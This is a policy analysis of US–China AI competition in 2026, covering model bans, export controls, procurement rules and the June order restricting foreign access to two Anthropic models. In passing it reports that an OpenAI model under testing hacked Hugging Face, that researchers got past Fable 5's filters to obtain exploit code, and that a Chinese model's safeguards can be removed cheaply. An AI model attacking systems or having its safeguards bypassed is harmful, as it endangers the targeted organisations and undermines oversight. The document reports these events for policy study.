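# Policy Options for Restraining US–China AI Competition: Model Bans, Research Access and Middle Paths

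## How AI models cross borders and why governments want to limit them

The United States and China lead the world in developing artificial intelligence, and each has begun to limit how the technology passes between them. The United States started with hardware. Since October 2022 it has restricted exports of the advanced chips that companies need to build and run AI. By 2026 the dispute had spread to AI models, the trained programs behind chatbots and coding assistants. American officials fear that Chinese models could cause harm inside American networks and that attackers in China could misuse American models. Chinese officials have similar fears. The measures under discussion include bans, licenses, safety tests and limits that the two governments would negotiate.

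Much of the current argument began with Kimi K3, a language model that the Beijing startup Moonshot AI announced on July 16, 2026. K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, or weights, which are the numbers that training produces. Anyone who has a model's weights can run it. At first Moonshot sold only hosted access, so customers used K3 over the internet while its weights stayed on the provider's computers. Outsiders could not inspect, modify or run the model themselves, according to Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026). On July 27 Moonshot published the weights on Hugging Face, an American website where developers share models, as Lv (2026) reported in *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model*. That made K3 an open-weight model, meaning that anyone may download, run and modify its weights.

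Calls for restrictions began before Moonshot released the weights of its K3 model. K3 scored near the top of industry benchmarks and cost much less than comparable American models. Within four days, the Trump administration was showing signs that it could ban the most advanced Chinese models, according to Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026). Later that week, administration officials accused Moonshot of copying Fable, a model from the American developer Anthropic, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote that sanctions would be "on the table", according to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026). Moonshot denies the copying. The administration backed off for the time being after protests from Silicon Valley, according to New York Times reporting cited in The Decoder's *Silicon Valley's rift over open source pushes back contemplated White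 House bans*.

### Where the two countries stand in late 2026

American companies lead with closed models, whose weights they do not publish, while the strongest open-weight models are Chinese. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured the gap between open-weight and closed models in days. For each open-weight model, Raschka found the first day a publicly available closed model had reached the same score on an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis.

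| Model | Developer | Weights | Score on December 3, 2026 | Days behind the closed leaders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic (US) | Closed | 368 | 0 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot AI (China) | Open | 337 | 93 |
| Amazon Ergo | Amazon (US) | Open | 323 | 177 |

The original K3 was 95 days behind at its release. Other measures give longer lags. The research group Epoch AI calculates that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023. It also finds that every frontier model in that time, meaning one among the most capable when it was released, came from the United States. These figures understate the American lead if American labs reached the same scores earlier with models they kept private, which Raschka says is possible.

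The lag limits what a government can gain by withholding a model. If Washington blocks Chinese access to the best American model, anyone in China can probably download one with similar general ability a few months later. The wait may be longer for particular dangerous skills. Axios reported that American and British government testers rated K3's hacking ability significantly below that of other frontier models.

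### Five routes across a border

AI capability crosses borders through five routes: downloaded model weights, access to hosted models, model outputs that a rival uses for training, chips and rented computing, and people and papers. The routes differ in who can close them and how late they can still be closed.

Downloaded weights are the hardest to stop once they are published. The developer can decide not to publish them, and a government with authority over the developer can forbid publication, but both have to act beforehand. Moonshot or Beijing could still have withheld K3's weights during the eleven days between announcement and publication. In Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict*, a former official who led the State Department's AI diplomacy points out that no prohibition can recall weights after someone has saved them on a server.

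Governments and developers can still keep some control over large-scale use after a model is published. The K3 files take up 1.56 terabytes (Willison, 2026, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*), far too much for an ordinary laptop, so many businesses will use the model through a cloud company. A government can order the cloud companies on its territory to stop offering it. Moonshot also keeps some control through K3's license, which requires any company that sells access to models and takes in more than $20 million a year to sign a separate agreement with Moonshot before using K3 commercially.

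The provider of a hosted model keeps control over who uses it, and can close an account or block a whole country in minutes, by its own choice or on a government's order. Moonshot, for example, stopped accepting new subscriptions three days after unveiling K3 because it didn't have enough computing capacity to meet demand. Krywko (2026) explained in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* that publishing the weights would let other organizations run the model on machines that Moonshot did not have to supply.

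Hosted access is hard to restrict because providers cannot easily tell who their customers are. American AI companies officially refuse users in China, but their models are popular among Chinese researchers, who connect through overseas proxies that hide where a request comes from. MacCarthy (2026), in *How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle*, writes that the Chinese authorities tolerated this for a long time. They have since told users to uninstall Anthropic's models, citing security flaws that would allow American surveillance. So the receiving country can also close this route, but less easily than the provider, which can switch off the model at the source.

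Developers can also train a model on the answers of a stronger hosted model, which is called distillation. Only the provider sees the questions arrive, so it has the best chance of spotting a customer who is collecting answers in bulk. Once another developer has the answers, a government can do little except punish the company that took them.

Some evidence suggests that providers can make the harvesting harder. The Chinese developer Z.AI planned to release its next flagship, GLM-5.5, in November 2026 but missed the date. A person familiar with the matter blamed the delay partly on increasingly effective safeguards against distillation, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). This is a single anonymous account of one model, and Z.AI did not immediately respond to a request for comment.

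Companies can get the computing power to make a model by importing chips or by renting access to chips abroad. A government can refuse to license a chip export, but it has no practical way to retrieve a chip that has reached a Chinese data center. Rented access is easier to withdraw. A Chinese company can train its model on American chips in Malaysia without importing any of them, and the data center's operator can end the service at any time. Until recently, American law barred sales of the most advanced chips to China but did not restrict most remote use. A Commerce Department rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 now requires licenses for advanced chips going to data centers that provide large amounts of computing to Chinese companies. Operators that already serve such customers on that scale have 90 days to obtain a license, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues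 Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

Enforcement of the older rules has been uneven. The Justice Department is criminally investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of diverting advanced Nvidia chips to China. The Commerce Department first looked into the company in 2024, but the delay in restricting its supply did not become a public dispute between cabinet members until November 2026 (ABC News, *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI*, 2026).

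People and papers are the oldest route, and the one where a government must act earliest, because it cannot make a researcher who has gone home forget a method. It can refuse a visa, or require a license before a laboratory shares controlled technology with a foreign colleague. American law treats such sharing inside the country as a "deemed export", so even a conversation in California can count as an export. Employers can also decline to hire a researcher, and authors can keep their results private.

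Knowledge also moves in both directions. Moonshot released K3's weights along with a detailed technical report and three of the software tools it had used for training, which American engineers can study freely. China leads the United States in AI publications, while American developers produced 50 notable models to China's 30, according to a summary of Stanford University's 2026 AI Index by Caixin Global (2026). A barrier to papers would therefore keep American researchers from reading a good deal of Chinese research.

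A Chinese developer who loses one route to American capability can also rely more on the others, which is a reason to doubt any estimate of what closing a single route would achieve. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) divide Chinese capability into what China produces from its own chips, talent and data and what it draws from the United States. The American sources include smuggled computing power, distillation, espionage, returning researchers and the help that Chinese engineers get from using American models in their work.

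### The agencies in charge

An export control is a rule that requires government permission before an item, software or technology goes to a foreign place or person. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs these controls in the United States. It also keeps the Entity List, which names foreign organizations that cannot receive controlled American items without a license. According to the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, BIS extended its controls in January 2025 to the weights of the most advanced closed models, starting with those that took at least 10^26 computational operations to train. Four months later the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce that rule, and the November 2026 rule on rented computing removed the export classification for model weights.

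The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), also within the Commerce Department, tests AI models. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which can issue testing guidelines but cannot make them binding.

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) must approve an AI service before its developer, foreign or domestic, can offer it to the public in China. Its review focuses on political content, and according to MacCarthy, China has approved no American model. The Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) runs export controls, and its role could grow. After the American accusations against Moonshot, Lawfare reported that Beijing is apparently considering export restrictions on Chinese AI technology, including open-weight models.

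### Four aims that pull apart

People who favor limits on AI models have at least four aims: to deny an adversary a dangerous capability, to keep untrusted software out of their own systems, to protect companies from copying or competition, and to slow the race itself. Political debate tends to treat these aims as one, but a tool that serves one may do nothing for the others. In the summer of 2026, for instance, the White House agreed on a framework under which developers can voluntarily submit closed models for government review. "This was never going to be the right tool for Kimi K3 or Qwen," the policy consultant Joseph Hoefer said in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), referring to open models from Moonshot and Alibaba. Some tools even undermine another aim that their supporters hold.

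Denial means keeping an adversary from getting help with, say, a cyberattack on a power grid or the design of a biological weapon. Controlling hosted access works well for this. American authorities have used export controls to decide which new American models reach the general public and which go only to approved users, partly because they suspected that entities in China would use them against American infrastructure. But foreign customers noticed that Washington could switch off a service they relied on, and this weakens the campaign to keep Chinese software out of allied networks. MacCarthy argues that it will now be hard to persuade other countries to give up Chinese models when American ones "might vanish overnight".

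The concern about untrusted software is that a foreign model might send its users' data abroad, write insecure code or repeat a government's propaganda. Running downloaded weights on one's own machines removes the first risk but not the other two. A ban would deal with all three, but it would also block legitimate uses. After an OpenAI model undergoing tests hacked Hugging Face, the site's staff asked a closed American model to help analyze the attack. The model's safeguards, the training and filters meant to make it refuse dangerous requests, treated the work as hacking and blocked it. The staff then ran GLM 5.2, an open-weight model from Z.AI, on their own equipment and got the analysis they needed, according to Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models*. A ban on Chinese models would have denied them that tool in the middle of an attack. An equally capable American open model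 would weaken this objection, but by Raschka's count the best one is still about three months behind its Chinese counterpart.

Protecting companies is a commercial aim, though its advocates often describe it in terms of national security. They object to distillation, but also to the simpler problem that Chinese models are cheap and popular with American firms. David Sacks, an outside adviser to the White House, accused the leading closed labs of wanting the government "to eliminate their open-source competition", and Axios judged that a ban could lock in the dominance of OpenAI and Anthropic. If so, it would conflict with any wish to slow AI development, because customers who lost their Chinese models would send more money to the leading AI companies, which spend heavily on training new models.

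People who think safety research needs more time want to slow the race. One option is for American companies to agree among themselves to hold back, even without a deal with China. When tilmanr and Schaeffer examine this option, they worry that adversaries would catch up in the meantime, which would give China the capability that denial is supposed to withhold. They conclude that the size of today's gap matters less than how large it would be if American labs slowed down.

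Restricting chips and rented computing slows only the Chinese side. People familiar with the matter told The Business Times that Moonshot expects to take a year or more between major releases, up from six months, if it loses all its overseas computing. Scarcity has also led Chinese labs to use computing more efficiently. *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US* (Osmonbekov, 2026) describes this efficiency as helping them catch up, and Z.AI says a new design lets its 750-billion-parameter GLM-5.4 match models three or four times its size.

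## Barring Chinese models from the American market

As of early December 2026, no federal law or order stops an ordinary American company from downloading a Chinese model and building products on it. The bans in force cover government systems and some of the companies that supply them. Officials could attempt a general ban under several existing laws, or Congress could pass a new law. Either kind of ban would be hard to enforce once people have copied a model onto their own machines.

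### The Entity List and emergency powers

A committee of officials from several departments can add a foreign organization to the Entity List if it believes the organization is acting against American national security or foreign policy interests. The listing requires a license only for exports to that organization, so it doesn't forbid Americans from downloading the organization's models.

Z.AI's experience suggests that adding Chinese labs to the Commerce Department's Entity List would not cut off American access to their models, although one source told Axios that it effectively would. The department listed Z.AI, which American officials usually call Zhipu, in January 2025. The American coding platforms Cursor and Windsurf have integrated its models anyway, Just Security reports, and Hugging Face used one to investigate the attack on its own systems.

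A listing still has some indirect effect. An American company could break the rules by sending controlled technical information to a listed developer, for example in an engineering meeting or in a prompt to a model on the developer's servers. A listing would also complicate the separate agreement that Moonshot requires from larger companies that sell access to K3. Cautious lawyers might tell their clients to avoid a listed developer's models. But a startup that downloads free weights doesn't need to send Moonshot anything.

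An emergency order could reach much further. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) of 1977 lets a president who declares a national emergency over a foreign threat block transactions in which foreigners have an interest. Such an order binds everyone under American jurisdiction, and people who break it willfully can go to prison. The sanctions that Treasury Secretary Bessent mentioned in July would normally rest on this law. If the Treasury blocked Moonshot's property, American companies could no longer pay for its hosted service or sign license agreements with it.

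However, IEEPA exempts "information or informational materials", so the president cannot use it to directly or indirectly block imports of these, whatever their format. Congress added the exemption in 1988 with books, films and recordings in mind. In 2020, federal judges relied on it to block President Trump's first attempt to ban TikTok, because the ban would have restricted the videos that users shared.

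Courts have not decided whether model weights qualify for IEEPA's exemption for informational materials, because the administration has not used the law to bar Americans from using Chinese models. A developer could argue that a file of numbers, published for anyone to read, is plainly information. The government could answer that a model is a working tool, more like antivirus software than a book. The Treasury has traditionally applied the exemption only to material that already exists at the time of the transaction. Under that reading, published weights have a stronger claim to protection than a hosted service, which generates its answers on request. An emergency order would then be weakest against open-weight models, which are already the hardest to control.

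### Supply-chain rules and a law like the TikTok ban

The Commerce Department's supply-chain rules fit the problem better. A 2019 executive order lets the department prohibit Americans from acquiring, installing or using technology from companies under a foreign adversary's control or jurisdiction. The department must first find that the technology poses an unacceptable risk. This authority is known as the Information and Communications Technology and Services (ICTS) program, and Just Security describes two ways to apply it to AI.

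The Commerce Department could restrict individual developers, as it did in June 2024 with the Russian antivirus company Kaspersky. The department reasoned that Russian law could compel Kaspersky to help the intelligence services, whatever the quality of its product. It could instead restrict a whole category of technology, as it did in January 2025 for internet-connected vehicles with Chinese or Russian components. Either kind of rule could bar American companies from hosting Chinese models or sending requests to servers in China.

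Both precedents concern products that are easier to control than a model. Antivirus software needs constant updates, so Commerce could make Kaspersky's product useless by forbidding the company to supply them. Commerce did not penalize customers who kept using the old version. A downloaded model keeps working without updates. The vehicle rule relies on carmakers and importers to certify their compliance to Commerce, which is practical because there are relatively few of them, whereas anyone with a large enough server can import a model.

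A company could also challenge an ICTS ban under IEEPA's exemption for informational materials, because the 2019 executive order draws its authority from that law. Commerce has no ICTS rule on AI models in force.

Congress could avoid that exemption by passing a new law, as it did for TikTok in April 2024. That law made app stores and hosting companies, but not users, liable for fines if they kept distributing TikTok after a deadline, unless its Chinese owner sold it. It applies to apps on which users have accounts and share content, so it doesn't cover a file of model weights. A similar law for AI could bar websites such as Hugging Face and cloud companies such as Amazon from offering Chinese models.

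A law barring downloaded Chinese models would probably be harder to defend in court than the TikTok statute, which the Supreme Court upheld in January 2025 largely because of the data the app collected on about 170 million Americans. A company that runs downloaded weights on its own machines sends no data to China, so the government would need another justification, and insecure code might be enough. If the government relied on propaganda in the models' answers, judges would probably apply a stricter First Amendment test, because the government would be objecting to the content of speech.

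A ban modeled on the TikTok law would also depend on a small number of distributors. It could stop casual downloads from Hugging Face, but developers could still get the same files from foreign websites or from one another. And a president can decline to enforce such a law, as Trump did in 2025 when he repeatedly postponed action against TikTok.

Congress has not passed a law of this kind for AI. Senator Josh Hawley proposed a broad ban on importing Chinese AI technology in early 2025. The Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, says the measures that policymakers began considering in the summer of 2026 resemble that proposal.

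### Bans on government use

Governments have had more success limiting what their own employees and suppliers may use. In July 2026, the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) ordered federal civilian agencies to stop buying products from the Chinese developer DeepSeek and to remove the ones they have. DHS did not publish the order until October (Nagle, 2026, *DHS Discloses July Order Stripping DeepSeek AI from Federal Civilian IT Systems*).

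The order rests on a 2018 law that set up a council to review risky suppliers. Anyone inside or outside the government can refer a supplier to the council. If the council recommends excluding a supplier, DHS can order the exclusion for civilian agencies, the Defense Department for defense agencies, and the Director of National Intelligence for intelligence agencies, according to Inside Government Contracts' *First Order Issued Under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act* (2025).

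The DeepSeek order covers the company, its affiliates and any product another company developed using DeepSeek's technology. Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI* (2026) gives the fullest account. Agencies had 60 days to request an exception, but DHS published the order 88 days after its release date and did not explain how to count the 60 days. A Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson accused Washington of overstretching the idea of national security.

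Most of DHS's reasons concern DeepSeek's hosted service and phone app. The service's servers are in China, its sign-up process collects personal information, and researchers found serious flaws in the iPhone app. These dangers disappear when an agency runs downloaded weights on its own machines. DHS also wrote that the models themselves may contain malware or other security flaws, a concern that applies to local copies too.

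The order is also limited to DeepSeek, so an agency could switch to a model from Moonshot or Z.AI without violating it. Orders under the 2018 law apply to private companies only if they are federal contractors or subcontractors, according to the rule's text on GovInfo. Even contractors can't be sure what such an order forbids, because the contract rules do not define prohibited "use". National Law Review pointed this out when discussing an earlier order against the software company Acronis.

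A separate contract clause from the General Services Administration (GSA), which handles much of the government's purchasing, took effect on October 19. It includes requirements on a model's origin, ownership and foreign control. According to Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, the clause applies when the government buys AI but generally not when a contractor uses AI internally.

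GSA made an exception for fully open models, whose developers have published the training code and data as well as the weights. Prime contractors don't have to pass the requirements on foreign control for these models down to their subcontractors. Models with only their weights public don't qualify. The law firm Wiley sets out these definitions in *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*. Nvidia, Microsoft and Palantir had objected to the possible exclusion of open-source AI from government work. Nvidia's Bruce Andrews wrote that obligations "should follow the data, not the model's authorship".

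Other federal measures are also limited to government systems. Bot Mutiny mentions a December 2025 law against using DeepSeek in national security systems. A Senate bill would have the White House budget office write standards for removing DeepSeek's app from executive agencies, according to Congress Docket's *A bill to prohibit the use of DeepSeek by the executive agencies*. The No Adversarial AI Act would go further and ban all AI from foreign adversaries on federal systems. Congress had not passed it by October 19, when its sponsor, Representative John Moolenaar, promoted it in the House Select Committee on China's *DHS Blocks China-Based DeepSeek From Federal IT Systems* (2026).

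By February 2025, the executive branches of Texas, New York and Virginia had restricted DeepSeek, and legislators in Georgia and Kansas had introduced bills to keep Chinese models off state devices, according to Inside Global Tech's *U.S. Federal and State Governments Moving Quickly to Restrict Use of DeepSeek* (2025). One executive order covers state-issued devices, contractors who use state equipment, and anyone on a state wireless network. These measures leave private companies free to use DeepSeek on their own computers.

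### Plans that officials dropped in 2025

Officials in the Trump administration had considered broader restrictions well before K3. According to Axios, in 2025 the Commerce Department thought about adding several Chinese AI labs to the Entity List. That summer it circulated draft rules that would have used its supply-chain powers against Chinese open-source models. The National Security Agency (NSA) and the White House cyber office considered an advisory about threats from Chinese labs, which would have discouraged companies from using the labs' models without forbidding it. A fourth plan would have made companies that host Chinese models liable for security failures.

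Officials who worried about stifling innovation stopped all four plans. Axios relies on unnamed people close to the administration, and neither the White House nor the Commerce Department responded to its questions, so it is hard to know how close any of the plans came to adoption. One of these sources said leading AI labs or their allies approached the administration every three to five months with an idea for banning open-source models. By July 2026, some of the plans' opponents, including the White House adviser Sriram Krishnan, had left, and officials who favored restrictions had become more vocal.

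A formal ban may not be necessary to change what companies do. One person familiar with the discussions told Axios that what is happening is "slower and more durable," pointing to purchasing rules, threats of Entity List action and public pressure on companies that use Chinese models. Dean Ball, a former White House official who now works at OpenAI, has argued for government guidance that would make Chinese open-weight models a regulatory risk for their users, according to the policy institute CEPA.

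This kind of pressure avoids the legal problems of a ban because companies have no order to challenge in court. It also falls unevenly, since a large company with government customers and a legal department has much to lose from a public accusation, while a small startup may never attract attention.

The administration has since taken up at least part of the abandoned approach. In September 2026 the NSA, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published an advisory accusing DeepSeek and five other Chinese companies of large-scale distillation. The advisory concerned copying, so it gives companies a reason to distrust the developers but little information about whether their models are safe to run.

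### The House chairmen's report of November 2026

Congress has applied the most visible pressure. In April 2026 the Republican chairmen of two House committees, Moolenaar and Andrew Garbarino, began investigating American companies that use Chinese models. They sent letters to Airbnb and to Anysphere, which makes Cursor, and later examined the delivery company DoorDash. They published their report on November 20. *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the companies were using Chinese models for customer assistance, coding and taking inventory.

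The chairmen compare Chinese AI to Huawei and ZTE telecommunications equipment. A House committee warned about that equipment in 2012, but small and rural carriers kept buying it because it was cheap and worked well. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion program to replace it. The chairmen fear that Chinese models are spreading in the same way and that Beijing wants other countries to depend on them (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026). They write that Chinese developers are running heavy losses with state support and that some have begun to require large commercial users to sign separate agreements.

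The comparison holds better for dependence than for the cost of removal. A carrier has to send workers to replace a radio on a tower, while a company can swap models without touching hardware, though the chairmen estimate that this can take months of work. Radios are easier to find, however. A company can adapt a model, rename it and include it in other products, and the chairmen concede that those copies are far harder to trace.

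The chairmen's report contains 12 recommendations. The chairmen want the government to build up American open-weight models, test Chinese models systematically and set a standard for documenting where models come from. Companies would keep an "AI bill of materials", a list of the models and other components inside a product. The chairmen would also bar Chinese models from federal contract work and from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure, such as power and water systems. The main recommendations Smalley lists do not include a ban on ordinary commercial use.

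A rule for critical infrastructure would go beyond anything now in force, because private companies own much of that infrastructure and many of them hold no federal contract. Officials would have to decide which functions count as sensitive. Controlling equipment at a power station clearly would, but the case is less clear for the utility's customer service chatbot or the coding assistant its software supplier uses.

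Congress is also considering persuasion, through a bill advanced in September that would promote American open-source models and publicize the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026).

### A model that a startup has already downloaded

Suppose an American startup downloads Kimi K3 in August 2026, trains it further on medical billing records, renames it, and sells it to hospitals. In December, the US government announces a ban on Chinese models.

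The government would have no simple way to identify the startup. American companies don't have to register the models they use, and hospitals would see this one under its new name. Hugging Face may have a record of the download, but many people download models to test them, and the startup could have obtained the files elsewhere. If the startup rents servers, its cloud provider knows that it is running something large but may not know what.

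A former employee might report the company, or a customer might ask where the model came from. Investigators who obtained the weights could compare them with the published K3 files. Further training usually leaves much of the original recognizable, although developers can disguise it. But investigators would first need a reason to suspect this company and the legal power to demand its files. The House committees spent seven months examining three well-known businesses using document requests and briefings, and examining thousands of small companies would take much longer.

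Officials would also have to define what counts as a Chinese model. The Atlantic Council asks how a ban would treat an American company that runs a Chinese model on local servers, a model that an American startup has improved, or a modified version that someone hosts in Europe. A rule that covered only the original files would be easy to evade, but extending it to all models derived from them would require a cutoff, since an engineer might reuse a small part of a Chinese model or train a new one on its answers.

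Even if investigators found the startup, their powers would depend on its customers and on which Chinese model it had used.

| What the startup does | What officials can order now | What a Commerce supply-chain ban could add |
|---|---|---|
| Runs K3 on its own servers for private customers | Nothing | An order to stop using it |
| Uses K3 through an American cloud company | Nothing | An order to the cloud company to withdraw K3 |
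| Sells a product built on DeepSeek to a federal civilian agency | The agency must remove it unless it gets an exception | An order to stop private sales too |
| Uses DeepSeek internally while working on a federal contract | Unclear, because contract rules do not define "use" | A clear prohibition |
| Sells a chatbot built on K3 under the GSA clause | The government can suspend its use at any time | An order to stop private sales too |

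A bill of materials would make discovery easier, because the startup would have to declare K3 to its customers. Honest companies would comply. A company that lied would face some risk of exposure by an employee or a competitor, which might deter businesses with a reputation to protect but would do little to deter a criminal or a foreign intelligence service.

A ban would work best against companies that offer Chinese models openly, such as the cloud providers that most K3 users will need. Smaller Chinese models are harder to block because some can run on equipment a small office could buy.

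### How widely American companies use Chinese models

American companies use Chinese models mainly because they cost less. CEPA reported in August 2026 that K3 costs half as much as OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and is not far behind it in capability. The House chairmen similarly found that price, easy customization and near-frontier performance drive adoption, and that the United States has no open-weight alternative that competes on both price and performance.

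The price advantage may shrink. Investors and state funds cannot cover Chinese developers' losses forever, and companies that now publish weights could start charging for them or keep them private. A startup that has already downloaded a model would keep that version, but it would eventually need a better one.

Estimates of how much companies use Chinese models conflict because they measure different things. The most dramatic figure, about 61 percent, comes from OpenRouter, a marketplace through which developers send requests to many models. It covers only traffic to the site's most popular models during a single week in early 2026. A December 2025 study by OpenRouter and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz found that Chinese open models had averaged about 13 percent of all OpenRouter traffic over the previous year, and nearly 30 percent in their best weeks.

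Neither number measures the Chinese share of the American market. OpenRouter has customers all over the world, and developers who want to compare prices are especially likely to use it. Its figures omit companies that buy directly from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, and counting them would lower the Chinese share. The figures also omit companies that run downloaded weights themselves, and counting those would probably raise it. Another common claim, that Chinese models account for more than a third of enterprise use, covers only business customers, so it can't confirm or contradict a figure for all of OpenRouter's traffic.

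A survey by the startup investor Y Combinator of founders in its own network found that nearly half of respondents used open-weight models to power their products. That figure is a share of companies rather than traffic, and it includes users of American and European models as well as Chinese ones. The survey suggests that a ban would affect many startups, but it does not show how many depend on a Chinese model.

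The House chairmen say that Chinese models are already widely used across the economy and that much of this use is hard to track. If so, nobody can say with much confidence what a ban would cost.

### The argument over a ban

Supporters of restrictions make several security arguments, and a ban would address some much better than others. A former diplomat warns in Just Security that Chinese models carry propaganda and security flaws even when an American company runs them in the United States. The security firm CrowdStrike found that DeepSeek-R1 was up to 50% more likely to write code with severe flaws when a prompt touched on subjects that are politically sensitive in China.

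A ban on government use would miss software that a startup wrote with a Chinese model and later sold to a defense contractor. This gap is the strongest reason to extend restrictions beyond government. But American models write insecure code too, and a buyer could test the software whatever model produced it. The CrowdStrike result concerns one older model, and it doesn't show that anyone in China planned the effect.

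The House chairmen put more weight on hacking. They cite an American developer's September finding that Z.AI's newest open-weight model could build complete cyberattack tools on its own. The developer judged it comparable to Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier. The House Homeland Security Committee says anyone can remove the Z.AI model's safeguards with a few thousand dollars' worth of computing. The chairmen also describe autumn breaches at several of South Korea's largest banks, in which the attacker reportedly used a Chinese hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model.

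These are serious dangers, but an American import ban would barely reduce them. A hacker willing to break into a bank will not obey a rule against downloading a model, and many attackers live outside the United States. A ban would mostly affect the companies they attack, some of which may need an open model to defend themselves, as Hugging Face did.

The case against a ban is largely about competition. In July 2026, Nvidia, Microsoft, Dell and other large companies signed a public letter defending open-weight models (the Atlantic Council dates it July 24, Just Security July 27). The companies argued that open models spread the benefits of AI and may make it safer. According to CEPA, they also wrote that closed systems can fail in ways outsiders cannot detect, and that relying on a few of them creates single points of failure.

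The letter doesn't mention China, so it is a weaker argument against a targeted ban than some of its supporters suggest. A government could restrict Chinese weights and still welcome American ones. Some signatories also have a commercial interest in open models. Nvidia sells the chips that open models run on, and cloud companies earn money by hosting them.

On July 22, Y Combinator and 178 other founders and companies wrote that a ban would "function as a tax on intelligence", because American startups would pay more while their foreign competitors kept access to every model. Suhail Doshi of the startup Particle predicted "hundreds of companies that instantly die". That seems exaggerated, since most companies could switch models, but a business with thin margins might not survive if its AI bill doubled.

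White House adviser David Sacks has accused the leading closed labs of trying to eliminate their competitors, and calls those labs a duopoly by revenue. OpenAI's conduct complicates the accusation. CEPA lists the company as a signatory of the letter defending open weights, although Ball, an OpenAI executive, wants the government to discourage the use of Chinese open-weight models.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has warned that open-weight models carry special risks because a developer cannot revoke access, improve the safeguards or prevent misuse after release. The argument applies equally to American and Chinese open models. It supports limits on which models any developer publishes but gives little support to an import ban, which would leave the same weights available to everyone outside the United States. Anthropic would gain customers if its cheaper rivals disappeared, though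 that doesn't make the warning wrong.

The two sides disagree about a compromise that would leave the choice to buyers. Mark Montgomery, a cybersecurity expert at the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, told Smalley that companies and utilities will always ignore security for a lower price. Huawei's success with rural carriers supports this view. JP Schnapper-Casteras, a lawyer and technology investor who writes for the Atlantic Council, replies that the government can deal with specific misconduct without telling private companies what they may run. It can prosecute fraud and the theft of trade secrets, restrict chips, and refuse to buy Chinese models itself.

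The two sides are closer than the public argument suggests. The Just Security article describes Chinese models as a real threat but predicts that a rushed ban would fail. Schnapper-Casteras opposes a ban but accepts that the government may prefer American models in its own purchases. The House chairmen want to restrict Chinese models in sensitive work and want the government to help build a competitive American open model.

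Restrictions on sensitive systems have a reasonable chance of working because the government already inspects many of them and can require suppliers to disclose which models they use. Officials could also stop American companies from sending confidential data to models hosted in China while still letting them run downloaded weights. A general ban would add some protection against insecure code in ordinary business software, but it would raise costs for the companies that obey it and take useful tools away from researchers and security teams.

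A better American open model would reduce the costs of a ban, since companies could switch to it without paying much more. In August, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick was reportedly considering ways to encourage American labs to release one. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, still trails its Chinese counterpart.

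## Licensing foreign access to American models

For eighteen days in June 2026, the US Commerce Department required a license for any foreign person, anywhere in the world, to use two Anthropic models. According to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), this was the first time anyone had enforced export controls on access to an AI model. Anthropic could not tell its foreign users from its American ones, so it switched the models off for everyone.

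### Eighteen days in June

On June 9, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share one underlying model but have different safeguards. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong filters against help with hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer filters and was available only to partners in Project Glasswing, a program for organizations that use AI to find and fix software flaws. Anthropic had tested the safeguards with the government before the release. A person close to the company said the government had approved the release, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

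Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. An official said in Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* that the administration then asked Anthropic to pause the release, without success. White House adviser David Sacks similarly said that Anthropic refused to fix the weakness or withdraw the model.

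At 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring it to get a license before giving any foreign national access to either model, including foreigners living in the United States and its own foreign employees. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The company had about 90 minutes to comply, according to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), whose authors represented a customer that sued over the order. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, and it disabled both models worldwide that evening.

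Officials gave more than one reason for the order. In the letter, Lutnick cited a risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models. The official who spoke to Axios pointed to the weakness in the safeguards and said the models had to stay locked down until the government had hardened its own systems, perhaps within weeks. The conditions for lifting the order would depend on which reason applied, since Anthropic could fix the safeguards but could do little about the security of government systems.

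Anthropic complied with the directive and objected to it the same day. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) called the reported weakness narrow and said other public models could find the same flaws. It argued that if the government recalled models over findings like this one, companies could release almost no new models. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter supporting Anthropic's position.

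The company later tested the claim about other models. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several less capable models found the same vulnerabilities and that every model tested, including Moonshot's older Kimi K2.7, could write the same demonstration code. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but it named the models, so outsiders could check. Lutnick's letter offered no comparable evidence for the government's side.

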